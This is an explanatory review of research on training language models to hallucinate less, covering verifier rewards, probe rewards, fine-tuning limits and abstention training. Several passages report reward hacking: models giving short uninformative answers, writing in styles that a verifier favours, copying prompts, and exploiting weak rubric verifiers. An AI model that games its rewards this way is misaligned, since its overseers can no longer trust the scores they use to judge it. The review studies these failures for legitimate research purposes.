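The researchers collected the evidence before training. They used GPT-4.1 to pick out factual requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each request, they searched Google using the answer recorded in WildChat and stored up to ten web pages. They discarded requests with fewer than three usable pages.

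During training, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B writes eight answers to each request. For each answer, a keyword search finds the eight stored passages that match it best, each up to 512 tokens long. Qwen3-32B then reads the request, the whole answer and the passages together, and looks for contradictions such as a wrong date or name. Under its instructions, omissions are not errors, and a claim missing from the passages is acceptable as long as nothing contradicts it. An answer scores zero if Qwen3-32B finds a contradiction and one if it doesn't, and GRPO uses these scores to update the model that wrote the answers.

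An abstention contradicts nothing, so it also gets a reward of 1. Setting a = 1 and L = 0 in the earlier formula for the answering threshold, (a + L)/(1 + L), gives 100%. The reward alone therefore never favours an attempt over "I don't know". Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the model answering when it is likely to be right.

### Ranking the same answers both ways

The table shows how four possible answers to a request for a biography would score if the verifiers made no mistakes. For the Meta reward, μ is 0.1 and λ is 0, as in the main model, and we assume the judge prefers only the first answer to the original model's.

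| Answer | Plain precision | F/(T + 1) | Meta reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 relevant claims, one of them false | 95% | 0.905 | 1.005 | 0 |
| 2 relevant claims, both true | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 20 true claims about something else | 100% | 0.952 | 0.952 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Meta reward ranks the long answer with one error first, but only because of the relevance term. With three errors, the long answer's reward would be 0.910, and the irrelevant answer would rank above it. Binary RAR ranks the long answer last and gives the other three answers, including the irrelevant one, the same score.

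In theory, the all-or-nothing reward encourages short answers more than the continuous one does. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it as inherently resistant to gaming because it gives no partial credit for changes of style, but their tests show that this resistance depends on the KL penalty. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

The argument against partial credit is stronger on noise. Standard GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four answers score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so small differences that may be only verifier error affect training as much as large ones. Under Binary RAR, all four would probably score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also avoid the problem,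 by using a version of GRPO that skips the division.

But an all-or-nothing reward can also leave a model with too little to learn from. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being true, 4% of answers with 30 claims would be free of errors, and 71% of groups of eight answers would contain no error-free answer. *Only Say What You Know*, which uses both rewards as baselines, describes the binary one as sparse but robust. Training can work in practice partly because the verifier misses errors that the stored passages do not cover, so more answers pass.

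Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three rewards that fall between the two designs. The first gave a score of 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5. The second was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The third kept Binary RAR's evidence and verifier but had the verifier rate the answer from 0 to 10. All three led to less useful answers. The third is the closest test of the all-or-nothing rule. Under that reward, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly.

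### Results on Qwen3

The long-answer columns below give false claims as a share of all claims, and the short-answer columns give wrong answers as a share of all questions. The questions in WildHallucination are about things real users mention to chatbots, and those in PopQA are short questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The last two columns are averages for the smaller model.

| Training | Biographies (8B) | WildHallucination (8B) | PopQA (8B) | GPQA (8B) | Long answers (4B) | Short answers (4B) |
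|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| GRPO, general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

The paper gives two starting points for long answers from the 8B model. The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% in its introduction is for biographies alone, while the fall from 61.9% to 37.5% in its results section is the average for biographies and WildHallucination. The abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

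Rewarding general quality increased hallucination in long answers, consistent with the earlier evidence on ordinary preferences. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 points out of 10.

Binary RAR beat the VeriScore reward on every reported measure, but its lead with the larger model was only 0.3 points on WildHallucination. Its biggest leads were on short questions, where the model can earn the full reward by abstaining. In biographies, the average number of false claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

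The results show that Binary RAR works better than a continuous reward based on VeriScore alone, but not that it works better than the full Meta recipe. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their baseline as a VeriScore reward and mention no term for relevance, which the Meta researchers found necessary to preserve quality. They also stopped the baseline run after 1,000 steps instead of 2,000 because its scores on other skills were falling.

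### Rewards based on what the model already knows

A verifier that searches the web may reward a model for facts the model cannot reliably recall. Li and colleagues at Baidu instead reward facts that the pretrained model has already produced. Before reinforcement learning, they sample eight answers to each question from that model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They use the supported claims as a checklist for the question. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

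During reinforcement learning, a program compares each new answer with the checklist and counts the items that the answer states correctly (C), contradicts (X) or leaves out (M). The main part of the reward is

¼ · C/(C + X + M) + ¼ · C/(C + X) + ½ · (average truthfulness score of the answer's claims)

The first term encourages coverage, the second penalises errors on checklist items, and the third covers every other claim in the answer. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting, and discourage excessive length.

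The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall and precision come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, where full recall means 32 supported claims. The last column is for biographies.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.1% | 43.5% | 46.8% |
| FActScore | 53.2% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 48.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
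| Checklist and truthfulness | 68.1% | 55.2% | 61.2% |

Rewarding the checklist alone barely changed precision, and rewarding truthfulness alone made the model say far less. Combining the two raised precision by 12 points without lowering recall. When Li and colleagues started instead from Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, precision on LongWiki rose by only 3 points, while recall rose by 16.

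Li and colleagues also used these rewards to build DPO pairs for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Online training gave almost the same precision as DPO on LongWiki (59.7% against 58.4%) but much higher recall (66.3% against 50.5%). As in the Meta experiment, the main advantage of fresh answers was not in precision.

The method filters the model's own knowledge against Wikipedia before using it. It is designed not to teach the model new facts, and it rewards the model for repeating any error that passes the filter.

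### Rewards read from inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can indicate that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) turns these signals into a reward, using Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of language models.

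Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labeled claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated. Researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, to find claims and predict those labels. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

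A model might learn to fool the probes instead of fixing its mistakes. Prasad and colleagues therefore run the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which reads the text the model in training writes. Training can then affect the probes' scores only by changing that text.

Most of the headline 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on extra processing when the model is used. The full system monitors each answer with probes, generates 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim and inserts the best one. Inserting repairs made the rest of the answer more cautious, which contributed 35 of the 58 points, and the repairs themselves contributed 13. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less than the original while making almost as many claims (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it did not achieve this by saying less.

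Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so some of Gemini's errors may be counted as improvements. Prasad and colleagues audited its labels by hand to reduce this risk.

### Missing evidence and mistaken verifiers

When a verifier finds no evidence about a claim, Binary RAR accepts the claim, while VeriScore counts it against the answer. Accepting such claims avoids penalising true but obscure facts, but it also lets through fabrications that no stored page mentions. This risk is greater because Chen, Asai and colleagues found the stored pages by searching with an existing answer, so the pages may contain nothing about claims that answer did not cover. The test results suggest that the model did not shift towards uncheckable claims, because hallucination fell even on the long-answer test, which required positive support. VeriScore's stricter rule has the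 drawback noted earlier of favouring claims that a search engine can easily confirm.

A verifier can also misjudge evidence that it does have. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of such errors on medical and scientific answers, which a verifier scored against lists of criteria. When the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of judgements, the reward rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A verifier with 92% agreement reduced the problem but did not remove it. The criteria covered more than factual accuracy, but a factuality verifier with similar error rates could probably be exploited in the same way.

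Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their results because of the cost, which they put at about $4 per answer.

### The price of checking

Automatic checking also takes a lot of time and computing power, because online training requires checking every sampled answer. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer. The Meta group cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel, but needed 32 H100 processors for the checking, on top of 40 for training the model and generating its answers. Binary RAR checks the whole answer in one pass and processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

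Moving the checks to before training reduces the work needed to compute each reward. Li and colleagues found that VeriScore used about 334,000 input tokens and 33 searches per answer, while their own reward used about 1,450 tokens and no searches. Their preparation takes 20 hours, but they can reuse the results in later runs. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing probe rewards for 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

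These costs also make the results hard to verify independently. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the Meta method, they could run only a tenth of the published training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of their five methods, which did not include Binary RAR, and tested the trained models on four common benchmarks. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly improved on the original model. The attempted reproduction shows that a reduced version of the Meta method does not work, but leaves open whether the full version would.

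## The case for limiting what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can remove hallucinations, but it can also add them, as happened when Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model only on correct answers. Some researchers conclude that developers should restrict the update itself, by limiting which facts it teaches, how much it changes the model, or how much the model may hallucinate afterward.

### Teaching facts the model never learned

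In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on simple factual questions such as where Paris is. They first tested what the model already knew, using ten prompts per question, each with different worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a fact "unknown" if none of these answers was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right for only some of them.

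They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The model never abstained in this setup, so any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers.

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and then declined. A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

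accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, although the coefficient there was smaller (−3.0). In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on facts that had been highly known.

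Stopping early avoids most of this harm, and so does removing the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". They report accuracy on attempted questions, which converts to these shares of all questions:

| Answers to the unknown half | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
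| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, relabelling reduced wrong answers by 35 points and correct answers by 7. The baselines differ, so this is not directly comparable with the R-Tuning result on CRAG, which looks much worse. Relabelling was compared with a model that fine-tuning had taught to answer everything, whereas Wei and colleagues compared R-Tuning with the model before fine-tuning.

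Keeping only the best-known facts is too strict a filter. Training on maybe-known facts gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for highly known facts alone, mostly because it made the model better at recalling other half-learned facts. Gekhman and colleagues used only one base model and short questions, and they left open how to filter long answers, where a single example can mix known and unknown facts.

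### How a model learns to guess

A model may also learn from unfamiliar examples what kind of answer to give when it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model has trouble learning the link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, but can still lower its training loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions have in common. The best such "blind guess" is one distribution of answers for all of them:

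P_unf = the P that minimises the sum of loss(P, s_i) over the unfamiliar examples

where s_i is the target answer or the reward function for example i. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. In one training set, the right options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the right option for unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the probabilities from the model trained on the first set approached an even split over all four letters, while those from the model trained on the second approached an even split between B and C.

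A second test used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. When the unfamiliar training examples were labeled "I don't know", the model abstained more as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to random examples, its abstentions didn't depend on familiarity. Whether a model learns when to abstain therefore depends on which questions carry the label, and adding abstentions at random doesn't help.

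Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. With rewards of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but declined to answer them when abstaining earned 0. The second scheme was an early version of the ternary reward in TruthRL.

The argument also applies to reward models, which are trained to predict how an answer should be scored. A reward model will score unfamiliar claims too high if the unfamiliar examples in its training data had high scores. Kang and colleagues therefore trained one on answers generated by the same pretrained model it was built from. The unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced biographies with a factual precision of 64%, compared with 53% when the reward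 model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone. For film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The two models trained by reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from producing fewer false ones.

### Forgetting through interference

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on newer open models and tested three explanations for why learning one fact damages another. The model might learn to answer regardless of what it knows, it might run out of capacity, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

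The study's main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy held at about 96%.

To separate the explanations, one experiment trained a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, learning the city-like names lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while learning the codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts and names that mixed the two styles in different proportions, the drop grew as the names became more like real ones, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. A shortage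 of capacity or a general habit of answering should have caused similar drops for both kinds of name.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified picture of memory. Each subject x has a vector k_x (its key) and each answer y has a vector u_y. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of answer y for Milan by roughly

η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, so the update also pushes Milan towards Greece. If enough such pushes add up, Greece overtakes Italy. The key for Loc_fcfb46ee overlaps much less with Milan's, so the same lesson does little harm. This account predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many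 the model will lose.

Similar names may not be the only cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kang and colleagues studied how a model responds to questions it could never answer, whereas Kaplan and colleagues studied questions it used to answer correctly, so the results with invented places don't refute Kang and colleagues' findings.

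### Limits on movement

Developers can limit how much training changes the model with the KL penalty, which penalizes changes in output probabilities. They can also freeze some of the weights, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 leaves about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

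Kaplan and colleagues tested several of these limits in the same set-up. Their preferred method, self-distillation, first trains the model on known facts for one pass to teach it the task format. A frozen copy of this model then serves as the teacher. Training continues on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty when the model's token probabilities diverge from the teacher's.

| What training changed in Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Known facts still right |
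|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | over 93% | 91% |
| All weights, without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is fine if the aim is to teach a format or a tone. Self-distillation protects old facts while letting the model learn new ones. By contrast, LoRA and penalties on the size of the weight changes left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%. In the memory picture, a possible reason is that a KL penalty increases when the model's output for Milan shifts towards Greece, while a penalty on weights is the same for any weight change of that size.

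Self-distillation also worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it kept accuracy on known facts at about 95%, compared with 85–86% under ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing was harder to get right. Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that updating the whole attention block was not restrictive enough, so they had to update only one of its weight matrices.

The results also held on ordinary instruction data. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, lowered its accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5% with standard fine-tuning but raised it to 85.2% with self-distillation. The self-distilled model won 52.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 50.5% for the standard fine-tuned model, so the constraint did not make it less helpful.

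These reductions are real, but they apply only to hallucination that fine-tuning would have added. A constraint that holds a model close to an earlier version also preserves that version's factual errors. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether the constrained models abstain on questions whose answers they never learned. The paper reports that training only on well-known facts lowered accuracy on facts the model could recall only occasionally, from 15–17% to 4–5%. Ordinary fine-tuning left that accuracy at about 14%.

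Clipping, another common limit, controls the speed of change more than its extent. GRPO compares the new probability of each token with its probability under the model that sampled the answer. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, GRPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. But the next batch starts from the updated model. Ten rounds at that limit would multiply the probability by six, so clipping doesn't stop a model from drifting a long way over a full training run.

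Training on the model's own outputs is a milder restriction, because those outputs contain few facts that are new to the model. FLAME does this with factual answers from the pretrained model, and online reinforcement learning does it by design. These methods still need a verifier, because the outputs can repeat errors the model already makes.

### What the KL penalty does in Binary RAR

Binary RAR combines a reward for truth with a KL penalty that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the KL coefficient β while keeping the reward fixed, which helps separate their effects. At a β of 0.001, the model gave the short, uninformative answers mentioned earlier, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The reward therefore reduces hallucinations, while the penalty keeps the answers useful. With a stronger penalty,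 answers are fuller but hallucinations fall by less.

The right coefficient may depend on the model, because the main run on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 used 0.001, which failed in this comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training whenever a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any test of general skills. That rule helped preserve those skills, but the comparison of coefficients doesn't show how much.

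A toy calculation suggests that the penalty alone could not have kept the model answering. Suppose the original model abstains 1% of the time on questions where its answer has a probability p of being right. Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 for an abstention and, with a perfect verifier, an average of p for an answer. The formula given earlier for DPO implies that the best possible model's odds of abstaining are the original odds multiplied by exp((1 − p)/β). At β = 0.001, that model answers more than half the time only if p is above 99.5%. The trained 8-billion-parameter model attempted 45% of PopQA questions and got only 40% of those right, so it evidently stopped far short of the optimum. The early stopping probably helped keep it answering, as did the training requests, which came from ordinary conversations in which a bare "I don't know" is rare.

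### Limits on an outcome

Instead of restricting how far the model moves, a developer can restrict the result. Let r(x, y) be a helpfulness score and let h(x, y) be 1 if an answer contains a hallucination and 0 if not. The problem is then

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ]  subject to  E[ h(x, y) ] ≤ ε

where ε is the highest hallucination rate the developer will accept. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

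L(π, λ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · ( E[ h(x, y) ] − ε )

Training alternates between two steps. It updates the model to raise L, then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (measured rate − ε) )

where η is a step size. If the model breaks the limit, λ rises and hallucinations cost more. If the model is safely below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

TruthRL makes a convenient example, because its ternary reward amounts to λ = 1, with r equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and h equal to 1 for a wrong answer. Its Llama model was wrong on 19.4% of CRAG questions when it had documents to consult. With a limit of 10% and a step size of 2, the next multiplier would be

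1 + 2 × (0.194 − 0.10) = 1.188

The penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is now 1.188 instead of 1, which raises the confidence needed to answer, λ/(1 + λ), from 50% to 54%. If the error rate later fell to 6%, λ would drop by 0.08. With a constraint, the developer chooses the error rate and the algorithm searches for the penalty that produces it, whereas a developer who fixes the penalty finds out the error rate afterwards.

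A literature search found no study that controls a text generator's hallucination rate in this way, though one may exist. Among the nearest examples, *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this kind of multiplier update to train a hallucination detector. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits harmful content. Its multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and then fell, as the theory predicts, and looser limits made answers more helpful but also more harmful. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability of hallucination, but it does so when the model answers rather than during training.

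Developers have used fixed penalties on hallucination. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0.6% for an insurance model, against 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, with almost no loss on general tests. The rate comes from HHEM, an automatic check of whether a source document supports a summary. HHEM also supplied the reward signal in training, so the 0.6% is probably too low. The first version of the reward led the model to copy its prompt word for word, and a later one produced repetitive structures.

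A limit on an average can also hide bad results on particular questions. A model that hallucinated on 2% of common questions and 50% of rare ones would meet a 10% limit if no more than a sixth of the questions were rare. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore gives every training example its own limit and multiplier. Because a strict limit on every example may be impossible to meet, the method can relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty. The paper applies it to safety, the ranking of search results and software tool use, and reports fewer severe violations with performance largely intact.

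The tool task is the most relevant to hallucination. The model must decide whether to answer directly, ask a follow-up question, call a tool or tell the user that the necessary tool is missing. The constraint sets a minimum probability for the right choice and a maximum for each wrong one. This should discourage the model from inventing an answer when it lacks the information, but it doesn't limit how many of the model's answers are false.

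If this method were used to limit hallucination, the verifier's mistakes would affect training, because the multiplier changes with the hallucination rate the verifier measures. The helpfulness score would also have to reward correct answers strongly, because a model that always abstains satisfies any such limit.

### Safety refusals and truthfulness

Developers also train models not to comply with harmful requests, by penalising unsafe text or requiring refusals. Hounie and colleagues keep the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model, while setting a minimum probability of refusal on harmful prompts and a maximum on safe ones. They set the maximum because a model that learns only to avoid harm tends to refuse harmless questions too.

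A model that refuses a question, unlike one that abstains, may well be able to answer it correctly. Penalties on unsafe text can therefore reduce accuracy without any loss of knowledge. They may also lower the hallucination rate, because a model that refuses a question can't get it wrong.

Training a model to be more truthful might also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods that make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful by editing its internal activations as it answers. Both methods raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

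They then built their own edit by training a rank-1 LoRA module on wrong answers to TruthfulQA. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that leads towards false answers, and they pushed the model the opposite way. The last two columns give the share of harmful prompts, from two standard test sets, that produced unsafe answers.

| Strength of the push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe: AdvBench | Unsafe: StrongReject |
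|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The trade-off is large, but these results come from editing a model as it runs, not from training it with the penalties or verified rewards described in earlier sections. A strong edit in almost any direction might disrupt refusals, and the table has no random direction for comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Some of the attention heads that promote false answers also promote refusals, and disabling the 20 heads with the most overlap made the model much easier to misuse.

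A model can also answer more questions without becoming more truthful. One of the paper's examples contrasts a refusal to discuss race and crime with a "truthful" reply that quotes six crime rates. All six end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model invented them.

The proposed remedy keeps updates out of chosen directions in the model's internal space. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into simpler features, identifies the features that drive refusals. At every training step, the method removes the part of the update that lies along them:

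g⊥ = g − Π(g)

where g is the gradient and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal directions. In two dimensions, if the gradient is (3, 4) and refusal lies along the second axis, the model moves only along (3, 0).

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning the same Llama model on harmless commonsense questions. The last column is a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA.

| Training | Commonsense and language tests (average) | Unsafe: AdvBench | Unsafe: StrongReject | TruthfulQA |
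|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 34.6% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 33.2% |
| Refusal directions protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 36.5% |

(The paper prints an average of 56.15% for ordinary fine-tuning and claims a gain of 19 points, but its seven individual scores average 68.7%, which makes the gain about 6 points.)

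The constraint preserved refusals even when a tenth of the training data paired harmful instructions with harmful replies. With that data, the rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench was 86% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4% with the constraint. The evidence on hallucination is much weaker. The TruthfulQA score rose by only 1.7 points over the model before fine-tuning, and the training data were not meant to reduce hallucination.

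It is therefore still unclear whether training against hallucination weakens refusals. In the encrypted-messages example from Chaduvula and colleagues, only the factuality-trained model refused, which is some evidence that it doesn't. Developers could find out by running a test like AdvBench before and after such training. The ten tests of general skills that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for Binary RAR cover instructions, knowledge, reasoning and code, but not harmful requests.

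## Should a model learn to abstain or to state its confidence?

The methods that penalise wrong answers treat abstention as an action the model can take during training. Other methods have the model answer every question and report its confidence. Whoever deploys the model then picks a cut-off, and a program withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it.

Training a model to abstain is simpler than training it to state its confidence, because the model behaves in use as it did in training. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA also favour abstention, because a stated confidence improves the score only if it is used to decide whether to answer. The main argument for stating confidence is that one model can serve many uses. An abstention reward sets the threshold for answering during training, so a model trained to answer when it is more than 50% sure is of limited use to a company that needs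 90%. If the model reports a confidence, the company only has to change the cut-off.

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise the more serious objection that training a model to abstain can make it abstain on almost everything, including questions it would nearly always get right.

### How training can silence a model

Suppose a model answers a question with probability p and otherwise abstains. Let v be the log-odds of answering, log(p/(1 − p)), and let v₀ be its value before training. If the model is right with probability q when it answers, and a wrong answer costs L points, then answering earns (1 + L)q − L points on average. With a KL penalty of strength β, the slope of the training objective with respect to v is

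p(1 − p) · [ (1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀) ]

Inside the bracket, the reward pushes v up or down and the KL penalty pulls it back towards v₀. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets very little feedback on its answers, and the KL penalty weakens along with the reward.

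This does harm because a model decides whether to answer different questions with largely the same parameters. If each question had its own v, training would make answering more likely on questions worth answering and less likely on the rest. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 82%. A model that is right on 25% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones then loses 3.1 points on average by answering a hard question and gains 0.7 by answering an easy one. If four fifths of the questions are hard, answering them all loses an average of about 2.4 points per question, so training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, and it stops answering the easy questions too.

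According to Che and colleagues, this collapse needs three conditions. First, answering everything must lose points on average, which means the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold. Second, the decision to answer must depend on a signal with a limited range that all questions share. Third, the model must choose whether to abstain during training. In the kinds of model their proofs cover, removing any one condition prevents the collapse.

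The KL penalty does little to prevent total abstention, because the penalty has an upper limit. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the divergence at total abstention is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.02 points, far less than the 2.4 points lost by answering everything in the example. Swapping the two models in the divergence formula would make the penalty grow without limit as the share of questions answered approached zero, so the model would still answer some, but standard training does not use that version. Penalising changes in the weights also helped in simulations, although it still failed when the model could only weakly distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

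A developer could easily miss the collapse because it looks like learning on a chart of the reward. Abstaining earns zero and the average reward starts below zero, so the average rises as the model abstains more. Che and colleagues show that the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Anyone training a model to abstain should therefore track coverage as well as reward.

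### How group normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO adds a second problem. Take a group of eight samples with one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The rewards are −L once and 0 seven times, so the mean is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8. The advantage of the wrong answer is therefore

( −L + L/8 ) / ( L√7/8 ) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The penalty L cancels. A wrong answer that costs 1 point and one that costs 9 have exactly the same effect on the model.

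If the single answer is correct instead, its advantage is +√7. When answers are this rare, the average push toward answering is proportional to 2q − 1, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. A developer who sets L at 4.5 wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but GRPO will reinforce answering whenever that chance is above 50%. Between 50% and 82%, the model learns to give answers that lose points on average under the developer's scoring rule.

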